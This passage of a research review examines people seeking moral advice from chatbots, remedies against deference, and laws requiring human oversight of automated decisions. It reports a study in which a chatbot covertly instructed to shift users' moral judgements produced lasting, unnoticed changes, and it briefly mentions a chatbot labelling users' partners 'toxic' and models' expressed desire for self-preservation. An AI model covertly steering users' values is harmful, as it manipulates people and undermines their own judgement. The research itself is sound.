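People who prayed and attended services more often also reported asking chatbots for moral advice more often (r = 0.31 and 0.33). Religious behaviour accounted for about a tenth of the differences between people in how often they asked. The link may seem surprising, because the Vatican has cautioned against treating AI as a substitute for God, and a Catholic website had to withdraw the title of its AI "priest" within two days after complaints.

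Religious participants seem to have asked chatbots for moral advice more often mainly because they sought moral advice more often in general. The researchers asked about 13 other sources that were neither AI nor religious, and how often participants consulted these accounted for most of the link between religion and asking a chatbot. The chatbot appears to be one more advisor for people who already have several. This is mildly reassuring, because someone with several advisors is better able to notice when one of them is wrong.

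The belief that AI chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions accounted for about a third as much as the general habit in one sample and half as much in the other. This is the most direct evidence that people who credit chatbots with moral authority also tend to use them more. Among people with similar religious behaviour and answers on the other measures, those who rated chatbots' moral authority one point higher on a seven-point scale scored 0.3 to 0.5 points higher on how often they reported asking for advice.

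The causation could also run the other way, since a person who tries a chatbot, likes its advice and keeps going back may come to see it as an authority. Some people also choose high numbers on every question, which would make all of these answers correlate. Zheng and colleagues surveyed each sample only once, so they can't rule out either possibility. They also didn't ask whether people followed the advice. In the second sample, neither a general respect for authority nor a tendency to see chatbots as human made a separate difference once the researchers accounted for the other explanations.

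The donors' mistakes about their own use are a further reason for caution, because people who can't name the role they most often give a chatbot may also misjudge how often they ask it for moral advice. The daughter might not describe her question as a request for moral advice, because to her it is about her father.

### Population surveys

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, according to The Next Web (2026), so its results describe the public much better than records from people who already use chatbots. About half of adults used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily.

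The item closest to moral advice in Pew's list of uses is emotional support, which 10% of adults and one in five of those under 30 reported. The share who seek moral advice could be higher or lower than 10%. Someone who wants comfort after a row with her mother may never ask who was right, and someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague's expenses may not think of it as emotional support.

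Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reported that 33% of respondents were likely to ask AI which candidate best matched their views before the November 2026 elections, a use that involves people's values more directly. The figure measures expected rather than actual use. Giubilini and Savulescu might approve of such a request, since the voter supplies the values and the AI only does the matching. But a voter who follows the answer without checking the candidates' positions is relying on the AI to get the facts right, and perhaps to judge which of her values matter most.

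Aharoni's group found that people express less interest in moral advice from AI when a survey asks about it directly. But many people who would hesitate to say they want such advice will still ask an AI everyday moral questions, such as whether they were rude to their sister.

A more useful survey would avoid the word "moral". It could ask whether, in the past month, people had asked a chatbot if they or someone else had behaved badly, or what they should do about another person. It could then ask what the chatbot said, what they did, and whom else they consulted. If some respondents also donated their chatbot conversations, researchers could check how accurate the survey answers were.

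### Why low rates can still mean many people

Pew found that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support, with a margin of error of at most 1.6 percentage points. With roughly 270 million adults in the country, that is between 23 and 31 million people. If only one in ten of them also sometimes asked for a moral verdict, that would be more than two million people.

Sharma and colleagues consider 100 million conversations a day a conservative figure for a popular chatbot. At Claude's rates, about 48,000 of those conversations would involve severe potential for distorted value judgements, and nearly half a million would involve moderate potential. Another company's chatbot could have quite different rates, because it behaves differently and attracts different users.

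These figures are for conversations, and the number of people involved could be large or small. Suppose everyone has one conversation a day and one conversation in 2,100 is severe. If the severe conversations are spread randomly across users, about 16% of users will have at least one in a year. If they all come from people who hand over their moral judgement every other day, only about one user in 1,000 is involved, but each has more than 180 severe conversations a year.

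Someone who has 180 such conversations in a year may be losing the practice that Vallor thinks moral skill depends on, while someone who has only one, perhaps after a bad quarrel, still makes nearly all her moral judgements herself. A case counts as severe only if the outsourcing is systematic, which suggests that these conversations are concentrated among relatively few people. The researchers can't say how few, because they did not follow users from one conversation to the next.

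## Changes to models and interfaces meant to reduce deference

If people sometimes accept a chatbot's moral recommendation without weighing the reasons, developers could tell them more about the source, change how the chatbot answers, or make them think before they see a reply. Researchers have proposed all of these changes and tested some.

A remedy can fail by leaving people as deferential as before or by making them ignore good advice along with bad. If the daughter stops listening to chatbots altogether, she won't defer to one, but she also won't hear from one that she hasn't asked her father since his falls. A good remedy would make her less inclined to accept a verdict given without reasons and leave her just as open to reasons like that one. Most of the trials don't measure either how readily people accept unexplained verdicts or how open they remain to good reasons.

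### Telling users that the advice comes from a machine

Labelling advice as AI-generated is the easiest remedy, but it probably isn't enough on its own. In the experiments, people who knew that advice came from ChatGPT followed it about as readily as advice from a person.

The experiment in which 520 people discussed a decision with an AI or a supposed human supports the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues asked participants which way they were leaning before and after the conversation. The answers shifted about as much in both groups, and the two groups rated their partners about equally trustworthy. However, the supposed human was an LLM with a different style from the AI's, which could have hidden an effect of labelling the partner as human or AI.

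Krügel's group found a possible reason why labels have so little effect. In *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, people who had followed reasoned advice gave ChatGPT less moral authority than a "moral advisor" (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6). But they found ChatGPT's advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79), although the recommendation and the argument were the same. The researchers think people followed the advice first and looked for a justification afterwards, crediting ChatGPT's argument because they couldn't credit it with authority. If they are right, a label changes the reason people give for following advice but not whether they follow it.

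These ratings come only from people who followed the advice, which weakens the explanation. If the ChatGPT label put off some readers who thought the argument was poor, the remaining followers would find it more plausible on average without rationalising anything. The researchers reply that random assignment makes a real difference in plausibility unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee that the followers in each group are alike.

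A label also leaves out the instructions a chatbot's developer or operator has given it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot made people's judgements stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions, while the control chatbot produced no change. The shifts were large (Cohen's d of 0.74 to 1.58) and had grown two weeks later (1.04 to 2.07). Participants didn't notice the persuasive aim and found both chatbots equally likable and convincing.

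This study was small and tested deliberate persuasion, so its results may not apply to ordinary advice. They do suggest that changes in moral judgement can outlast the conversation, which the single-session experiments couldn't show. A notice saying "You are talking to an AI" would have been true of both chatbots, so it couldn't have helped users identify the persuasive one.

Some proposals would tell users more about the chatbot. Freire and colleagues describe three from a researcher named Birch: a short introduction to what the system is, regular prompts for users to change the chatbot's personality settings, and a chatbot that sometimes breaks character to say what it is. Changing the settings might teach users that developers can adjust how wise a chatbot sounds.

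Freire and colleagues also discuss banners that warn of low confidence, but note that a model's stated confidence is not a calibrated estimate. Weather forecasters can calibrate their forecasts by checking how often it rains on days given a 70% chance of rain, but there is no comparable outcome to check for a moral verdict about a care home.

Disclosure is still worthwhile because it has few drawbacks and people have an interest in knowing what they are talking to, even if knowing doesn't change their minds.

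### Refusing to answer, or arguing both sides

Developers can also train a chatbot to decline moral questions. Krügel's group reports that ChatGPT came to recognise the trolley problem reliably and stopped recommending either option. That removed the advice the group had been studying, but hardly anyone needs advice on this dilemma, and it is easy to recognise because it is famous.

They object that chatbots may miss less obvious dilemmas, because many everyday decisions involve moral choices. A chatbot that recognised every dilemma would have to refuse so often that it would be fairly useless.

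The daughter might ask for a letter accepting the place, a comparison of the fees at two care homes, or a gentle way to break the news to her father. She would not be asking about right or wrong, but each time she would be assuming that it is acceptable to move him. A chatbot that refused only explicit moral questions would help with all three requests, while one that refused anything connected with the decision would also withhold useful facts, such as what help he could get at home.

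When a chatbot refuses to answer a moral question, the user still has to make the decision, possibly with nobody else to ask, or can put the question to a different chatbot. Krügel's group did not test whether people who meet a refusal think harder, call a friend or go elsewhere.

A chatbot that argues both sides can keep the useful information. It could give the best case for moving her father and the best case for keeping him at home, without recommending either. The closest test of this is the three-week experiment in which users asked a balanced chatbot for slightly fewer verdicts than they asked the flattering or challenging ones. That is mildly encouraging, but the experiment didn't measure how users made up their minds.

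Two-sided answers can mislead when a question doesn't have two good sides. If the brother suggested stopping their father's medicine to save money, giving a paragraph to each side would make the idea seem reasonable. Someone has to make a moral judgement about which questions deserve balance. A chatbot can also favour one side by giving it the better arguments or the last word. Some users want a verdict, as readers of Appiah's column seemed to on a few dilemmas.

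### The Socratic advisor

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, wanted a machine that would improve people's moral reasoning without supplying the conclusion. They thought the advisor proposed by Giubilini and Savulescu left its user too passive. Once she has given it her values, she only has to accept or reject its recommendations, and it does nothing to make her question those values.

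Lara and Deckers describe an assistant that starts without a list of values. The user proposes an answer, the assistant looks for weaknesses in it, and the user decides. The assistant has six jobs: checking facts, clarifying concepts, checking the logic, comparing the view with ethical debates and common sense, warning about conditions such as tiredness, and advising on how to carry out the decision.

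In an invented example, a daughter says she will keep her father at home because it would be wrong to move him against his wishes. The assistant asks when he last told her what he wanted, and she says it was before his falls. It then asks whether by his wishes she means what he wanted then or what he would want now. She thinks he would still refuse to move, and says that people should always be free to take risks with their own lives.

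The assistant points out that she mentioned hiding her father's car keys and asks how that fits. She replies that his driving endangers other people. The assistant accepts the distinction but says many people would also protect someone from a danger he can no longer understand, and asks whether her father understands this one. She isn't sure. The assistant then reminds her that it is two in the morning and she has said she hasn't slept. She decides to talk to her father at the weekend with her brother there, and the assistant helps her plan what to ask.

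It never recommended keeping him at home or moving him. She herself found the distinction about driving, and she could use it again in another case. Vallor thinks moral skill depends on this practice. Richter makes the related point that judgement needs resistance to develop. Schools have examinations and ways to challenge a result, but a person alone with an agreeable chatbot may meet no resistance.

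Questions can steer people too. The question about the car keys pushes the daughter towards the care home, and one about how lonely her father might be there would push her the other way. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that keep the assistant from favouring particular values, but choosing what to ask requires some view of what matters. They present the check against ethical debates and common sense as neutral information, but *AI Moral Enhancement* observes that it comes close to substantive moral content.

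Their own view of computers makes this harder, because they wrote that they knew of none more sensitive to people's moral interests than a deckchair. A machine like that could catch a contradiction, but it would ask about the car keys only by chance. LLMs can ask such questions, though some did worse than ordinary people at spotting what mattered in Kilov's untidy stories.

Work on Socratic advisors offers much more argument than evidence. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara expanded the idea into SocrAI, a conversational assistant based on continuous questioning. Nautilus later reported that nobody had developed it commercially, although companies had contacted Lara. Richter discusses iSAGE, a proposed LLM that would advise a person based on her own evolving values, and quotes its designers as calling their contribution "theoretical only".

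Teachers used simpler programs long before LLMs. Lara and Deckers describe one about Dax Cowart, who was severely burned in an accident and insisted on his right to stop treatment. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer, and the program asked them at intervals whether to grant his request. It then showed them other perspectives that might change their minds. Lara and Deckers offer the program as a model for their assistant, but they don't present it as evidence that it made students better at moral reasoning.

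Anyone can now write a paragraph of instructions that makes an ordinary chatbot behave roughly like SocrAI, so a trial would be easy to set up. But users would have to spend more time and effort, and someone who asks a chatbot because she is overwhelmed by decisions may not want to answer six more questions.

### Training models to be less directive

Cheng and colleagues tested more modest changes to existing models. They called a reply oracular if it supplied an interpretation, a decision or a script. For example, if someone asks whether to do a PhD, "You should do it" is oracular even with evidence, but a reply that gives facts about PhD programmes, or offers support and prompts the person to reflect, is not. They used an LLM to classify the replies, and it agreed with two human annotators nearly as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

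The researchers first told models what the user wanted by adding one of three goals to each prompt: to work the matter out herself, to build lasting understanding, or to get an answer as quickly as possible. They tested three closed models, which only their developers can retrain (GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and four small open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families. Models gave fewer directive answers when told that the user wanted to work the matter out herself. The goal of lasting understanding helped slightly, while the goal of a quick answer made replies more directive.

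Users can do this for themselves, but they have to think of it first. The daughter will probably get a less directive answer if she adds "I want to work this out myself".

Next, the researchers let each model choose one of the three goals before replying. The closed models chose the quick answer 49–58% of the time, and the open models 0–8% of the time. Cheng and colleagues think this may help explain why the closed models are more directive. Choosing the quick answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because all these prompts had originally received a directive reply and many probably asked for one. A person who types "Should I accept the place?" may well want a quick answer, but nobody asked the people who wrote the prompts what they wanted.

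When the researchers gave models a vaguer instruction, to think about the user's long-term goals in their own words, the answers did not become significantly less directive.

The last intervention fine-tuned the open models. The researchers collected 6,821 prompts that had received directive replies and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a less directive reply to each. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. On prompts not used in training, this reduced directive answers about as much as prompting did. Gemini was also the main judge of the results, so some of the improvement may come from the models learning to write replies that Gemini classifies as less directive, though its agreement with humans makes this less worrying.

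### What less directive answers cost

Cheng and colleagues measured quality with a reward model, software that scores answers in place of human raters. The models that became least directive also got the lowest scores. After the preference training, models asked more clarifying questions, which are less immediately helpful, so the lower scores may mean that the answers were worse or only that they were less satisfying at first.

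Two separate groups, 198 people in all, saw pairs of answers. One group chose the answer they preferred, and picked the less directive one 46% of the time. The other group imagined wanting to reason about the situation and develop their own interpretation, and picked the less directive answer 53% of the time.

Both figures are close to half, and the second is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). The published p-values also seem to have been calculated as if each person's ten choices were independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The seven-point difference between the groups is better evidence that the goal matters. But the second group's instruction nearly described the less directive answer, so it is surprising that the figure wasn't higher. Perhaps some raters thought a clear recommendation gave them more to reason about.

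Nobody in this study took advice about their own life from the retrained models. The researchers say it remains to be tested whether less directive answers would lead people to ask for fewer verdicts. They also haven't shown that people would defer less. A reader can choose among options as thoughtlessly as she can accept a recommendation, for example by picking the one with the longest paragraph.

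### Why developers may prefer directive answers

Training can magnify a preference as small as 54% to 46%. If developers reward a model every time it gives the slightly preferred kind of answer, the model may end up giving that kind nearly always.

Cheng and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which directive answers encourage people to ask for verdicts, people approve of the answers, and later models are trained on that approval. Some of their results are consistent with this. In the older public data, GPT-4's replies were more directive than those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. When the researchers gave the same prompts to newer models, GPT-5.5 was the most directive, and the small open models were generally less directive than the large closed ones.

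The loop is plausible, but nobody has shown that it drives the trend. Larger models may just be better at giving people the verdict they asked for, and the preference model that Sharma's group tested did not strongly favour replies that took over users' judgements.

The commercial pressure against such changes is clearer. Of the 52 people who donated their histories, 81% said they turn to AI for personal questions because it is available when they need it, and 65% because it is faster or easier than asking a person. A company could lose such customers to a competitor if its chatbot answered every question with another question.

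But only six of the donors leaned towards wanting an AI to tell them what to do. Twenty-two leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 24 wanted an equal balance. They had just seen a report on their own habits, which may have affected their answers. Still, the answers suggest some people would use a less directive setting if companies offered one.

### What developers say they want

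Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves. Anthropic also wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people. By default, Claude should not share its opinions on divisive political issues, but it should not give vague answers just to avoid controversy.

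The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on neutrality. It instructs the assistant to present the significant views on disputed questions fairly and in their strongest form, but to call violations of fundamental human rights wrong. It also instructs the assistant not to flatter users or steer them towards an agenda of its own.

Anthropic accepts dependence that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. OpenAI's text on dependence is mainly about isolation and emotional reliance, and OpenAI asks the assistant to support people's ties to others. Suppose the daughter has plenty of friends and no attachment to the chatbot, but asks it for a verdict every time she and her brother disagree. Anthropic's test applies to her directly, because she might be unhappy about the habit if she noticed it, while OpenAI's text is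 less relevant to her.

Neither document settles how a model should answer her original question. Moving a father into a care home is not a divisive political issue or a clear violation of human rights. Either text could support a model that recommends the move or one that only sets out the considerations.

The models' measured behaviour does not always match the intentions stated in these documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were among the closed models that assumed about half the time that users wanted a quick answer. In the conversations Sharma's group analysed, Claude also told people that their partners were "toxic", which is hard to reconcile with being wary of promoting its own views. Those conversations took place a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they are not a clean test of it.

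Training on written principles can change at least what a model says. Richter discusses an earlier Anthropic method that replaced human ratings with AI feedback based on a list of principles. Researchers used it to train models that expressed less desire for power or self-preservation. Richter objects that these traits are more psychological than moral, and that the method lacks an ethical theory for determining which standards a model should meet. The method could also discourage directive answers, but developers would first have to decide when a directive answer is a fault.

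### Making users think first

Another approach changes what the user has to do and leaves the model as it is. An interface could ask the daughter for her own view before showing her the chatbot's. Cheng and colleagues cite *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that tested this approach on food questions with correct answers. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask to see it. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did.

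But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so developers again have a reason not to use them. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. People who don't enjoy it surrendered to AI more readily in Shaw and Nave's experiments, so this kind of friction may be less effective for the people who need it more.

Deciding before reading advice is not enough to prevent it from influencing people on moral questions. In the second and third studies by Landes and colleagues, participants recorded their own answers first, and the advice still swayed them. Answering first may have weakened the effect, but the studies had no comparison group to test this. Writing down an answer can also make people defend it, so they might dismiss a good reason because they read it afterward.

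Seeing their own habits may also lead people to change them. The site where people uploaded their chat histories showed them how often they had asked to be told what to think or do. On a 7-point scale, their average agreement was 6.1 that they had learned something new and 4.8 that the report made them think more carefully about how they use AI. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the report changed anyone's habits.

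### Making chatbots seem less human

If people defer to chatbots because chatbots seem human, a plainer style might reduce deference. Freire and colleagues recommend avoiding unnecessary cues such as emotional language, personal opinions and backstories, but the experiments they review give mixed results on whether human-like cues make a chatbot seem more human. In one, people found a chatbot with a human name and an informal manner more human-like than a machine-like version. In another, expressions of empathy made a chatbot seem more human when it was clearly presented as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. In a third, having the chatbot say "I" instead of "the system" did not make it seem more human overall.

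These experiments measured how human the chatbot seemed, but people may defer to one that doesn't seem human, for instance because it seems clever, as the Malaysian survey suggested. An impersonal chatbot could even gain authority by seeming objective, like the oracles in Keane and Tewari's comparison.

Human-like features also make systems easier to use, and removing them would lose that benefit. Freire and colleagues suggest adapting these features to the setting, using them more sparingly in medicine, education and therapy than where the stakes are low.

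### Teaching people about AI and about ethics

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel's group recommends education, suggesting that a basic understanding of how chatbots work may be enough to make people use them critically. But they also attribute the influence of advice to people's lack of firm moral views, and conclude that people need ethical literacy as well. They did not test either kind of teaching.

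Teaching people how an AI system works can make them feel closer to it. Freire and colleagues describe week-long workshops in which students learned to program Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Afterwards, the students thought Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they did not find it significantly less human-like. A related course improved students' understanding of several aspects of conversational AI, so people can learn how a system works without becoming more distant from it. Freire and colleagues conclude that courses should directly discuss the impression that the system has a mind.

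Ethical literacy fits the problem better, since people who have already thought about promises or the care of parents should need a verdict less. In Park's study, participants with stronger priorities among their values were more likely to refuse a bot's help, though that result was exploratory. But firm views can lead people to reject good arguments as well as bad ones. A man who is certain that children must never put a parent in a home will not defer to a chatbot, but he will also ignore a reminder in the chatbot's output that his mother has asked to go.

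A successful course would make students less influenced by advice that comes with a subtly flawed argument or no argument, but just as influenced by advice with a good argument. Teachers could check this by giving students all three kinds of advice before and after the course.

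## Laws and institutional rules on who may decide

Some laws and court rulings limit what people may hand over to a machine. Some reserve a decision for a person, such as a doctor, others let a system take part but require someone to oversee it, and others regulate how the system presents itself. These rules are harder to undo than a company's decision to make its chatbot less directive, which the company can reverse with its next model.

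Most of these rules apply where one party has power over another, for example to fire her or refuse her treatment. Several of the newest had passed but did not yet apply in December 2026:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations that make automated decisions about people | Applies since 2018 |
| California, SB 1120 | Health insurers | Applies since January 2025 |
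| Illinois law on AI in therapy | Therapists and anyone selling therapy | Applies since August 2025 |
| California, SB 947 | Employers | Applies from 1 July 2027 |
| California, SB 574 | Lawyers and arbitrators | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Makers of chatbots | Applies since August 2026 |
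| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Applies since January 2026 |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | Companies that offer them | Apply since 15 July 2026 |

### Decisions reserved for a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A typical case is a bank using software alone to refuse a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

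In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. Its draft would treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission is moving away from a general ban on fully automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the change similarly. La villa numeris, a French think tank, expected in *GDPR* (2026) that legislators would adopt the package by the end of 2026.

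California's stricter law on health insurers bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, "in whole or in part". Only a physician or another qualified professional may decide that a treatment isn't necessary, and that person must consider the patient's history and their own doctor's recommendation. A 2026 law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

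In Illinois, nobody may offer the public therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and to draft treatment plans that they then review and approve, but they may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make therapeutic decisions on its own. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so much of the advice people seek about how to live falls outside it.

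California will bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, after vetoing a broader bill in October 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he objected to the earlier bill's notification requirements for even "the most innocuous tools". According to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, SB 947's author wanted AI to remain a tool that humans control.

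### What "solely" leaves open

European data protection authorities say in their guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. Otherwise, a care home whose software recommends rejecting an application could avoid Article 22 by having a manager click "confirm".

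The EU's highest court closed another gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, automatically calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. SCHUFA could say it only supplied a number, and a bank could say its staff made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. This test is based on how much the score influences the outcome, which is better than asking whether a person was formally involved.

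A second rule in SB 947 applies when an employer "primarily relies" on a system's output to make a decision. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the employer must have a human corroborate the decision and tell the employee in writing that it did so. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". But once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

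The rule should catch some factual mistakes. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), software identifies a worker as chronically absent, but her file shows she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the finding against her.

Other mistakes could get through, because the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If software recommends firing a driver for his low customer ratings, a manager can look up the ratings, see that they are low and approve. She may never learn that one angry customer posted most of them. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required her to conduct an "independent investigation", but the final text doesn't.

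Checking the data also leaves out much of the moral question. Suppose a worker really did miss ten days, without formal leave, because her mother was dying. The reviewer might call the software's output incomplete, but the law doesn't require the reviewer to ask whether firing the worker would be fair. If the reviewer put that question to a chatbot, its recommendation would probably count as automated output too, because the law's definition includes recommendations that assist human decisions.

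A rule that names who must decide can't make that person think about the decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. California's rule would make such a practice easier to challenge, because nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. A doctor who spent two minutes on each file and always agreed with the software would be much harder to challenge, because her agreement could mean that she was deferring to it or that it was right.

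### Oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

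These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and the courts. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much. Participants who had rated AdviceAI's earlier answers as terrible still followed its next advice. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier question whether the law should require only awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk directly. They also argue that the law puts too much of the duty on the makers of AI systems, because overreliance depends partly on the setting in which people use them. For example, a tired caseworker with 80 files to finish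 by five o'clock may know about automation bias and still approve them all.

### Ben Green's criticism of human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, argues that such rules can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. His argument runs roughly like this:

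1. Governments justify using a risky algorithm by promising that a person will oversee it.
2. The evidence suggests that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, such as noticing when the algorithm is wrong.
3. So the promise makes the algorithm seem safe without making it much safer.
4. It also moves responsibility from the officials who chose the algorithm to the employees who operate it.

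Some of the evidence comes from experiments by Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen. Online participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again or miss their court date if released before trial. Seeing an algorithm's risk score made their predictions more accurate, but the score alone was more accurate still. Participants were also poor at judging their own accuracy and the algorithm's, and they responded to the scores differently for Black and white defendants.

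Overseers can increase the number of errors by overturning correct results. Suppose software gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of these mistakes but also overturns 5% of the 900 correct results, which adds 45 errors. The total rises from 100 to 105, even though anyone watching would see that she doesn't just approve everything.

There is less direct evidence that oversight makes people accept bad systems, but Bigman and Gray's results are consistent with this effect. Most of their participants accepted a computer's input as long as a doctor had the final say, though they had no evidence that the doctor would notice a bad recommendation.

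*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, gives a more hopeful picture, based on real decisions at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike Green and Chen's participants, they were professionals with other information about each family. If that information is why they did better, a law should ensure that reviewers have evidence the software didn't use, as the earlier version of SB 947 might have done.

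People may also want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy. If a care home turns the father away, he can ask a manager why, and she can be ashamed of her answer. Green could reply that this helps only if she can change the decision, and that otherwise she just takes the blame for it.

Green wants an agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, rather than let the algorithm decide alone. The public would review this justification before the agency could use the system. This is sensible when errors can be counted. When they can't, as with the care home, an agency could still test its overseers by slipping in recommendations that nearly everyone would reject and recording how many they approve. Rejecting them would show that the overseers notice obvious mistakes, but not that they judge difficult cases well.

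### The Colombian judge who consulted ChatGPT

In 2022, a mother in Cartagena, Colombia, asked a court to make her son's health insurer stop charging fees for his autism treatment and pay for his transport. A municipal judge ruled mostly in her favour. On 30 January 2023, Judge Juan Manuel Padilla upheld that ruling on appeal and included his exchange with ChatGPT in his decision. Africanews' *Unusual a Colombian judge consults ChatGPT to rule* (2023) reports that he asked whether an autistic child was exempt from such fees and ChatGPT answered yes. Padilla said the goal was not to replace judges.

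Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case because it was unsure whether a judge or an AI had made the decision. Its *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) upheld most of the ruling and extended the boy's right to transport. It found that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge, mainly because he had questioned it only after stating his position, identifying the relevant law and precedent, and deciding that the fees were a barrier to the boy's care. He then copied its answers into the judgment, with the stated aim of saving drafting time.

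The court still found that he had misused the tool. He had protected the boy's privacy by not entering personal data, but he hadn't fully met the court's standards of transparency and responsibility. To meet them, a judge must tell the parties that he used AI, explain why he needed it, show what it contributed and check that the information is true.

The judgment distinguishes descriptive questions from normative ones, meaning questions about what ought to happen. For general tools such as ChatGPT, this leads to roughly the following division:

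| Part of the work | May the judge use a general chatbot? |
|---|---|
| Establishing the facts and assessing the evidence | No |
| Applying the law to the case | No |
| Reaching the decision and reasoning towards it | No |
| Asking how to resolve the case | No |
| Asking what autism spectrum disorder is | Yes, if he checks and discloses the answer |
| Asking which sources to read on autistic children's right to health | Yes, under the same conditions |

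The court's reasoning rests partly on the fact that chatbots make mistakes and partly on the right to have one's case decided by the judge whom the law has appointed. Even a chatbot that never made a mistake would not be that judge, so the court treats handing over the decision as over-delegation. A GCED Clearinghouse account of the ruling also emphasises that judges can't delegate value judgements to machines.

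The Colombian court's rule is stricter than what many philosophers recommend for private moral advice. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai have little objection to people weighing a chatbot's reasons for themselves. A Colombian judge who asked a chatbot for the best arguments on each side would probably be asking a normative question, which the court does not allow. The difference seems justified, because the parties can respond to arguments raised in court but not to one the judge read privately.

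The test of whether the judge decided first is weaker. The court relied on the judge's statement and on the order of the written judgment, but a judge who consulted ChatGPT first could write his judgment in the same order. Even an honest judge might be mistaken about ChatGPT's influence, as readers of its trolley advice were. Deciding first did not fully protect AdviceAI's users either. In this case the risk was small, because ChatGPT agreed with both judges.

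It is also hard to separate describing from deciding. Padilla's question about the fees looks like a request for legal information, but the answer largely settled that part of the case. The court also tells judges to avoid "black box" systems, whose inner workings nobody can follow. Taken literally, that would rule out ChatGPT even for the descriptive questions the court permits.

Three organisations, including the digital rights group Fundación Karisma, told the court that a ban would only lead judges to hide their use of AI. The court instead set out twelve principles, including human control and "non-substitution of human rationality", and ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers the judiciary, to issue guidance. The council sent the ruling to everyone in the judicial branch (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024) and adopted guidelines in December 2024.

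### Guidance for judges elsewhere

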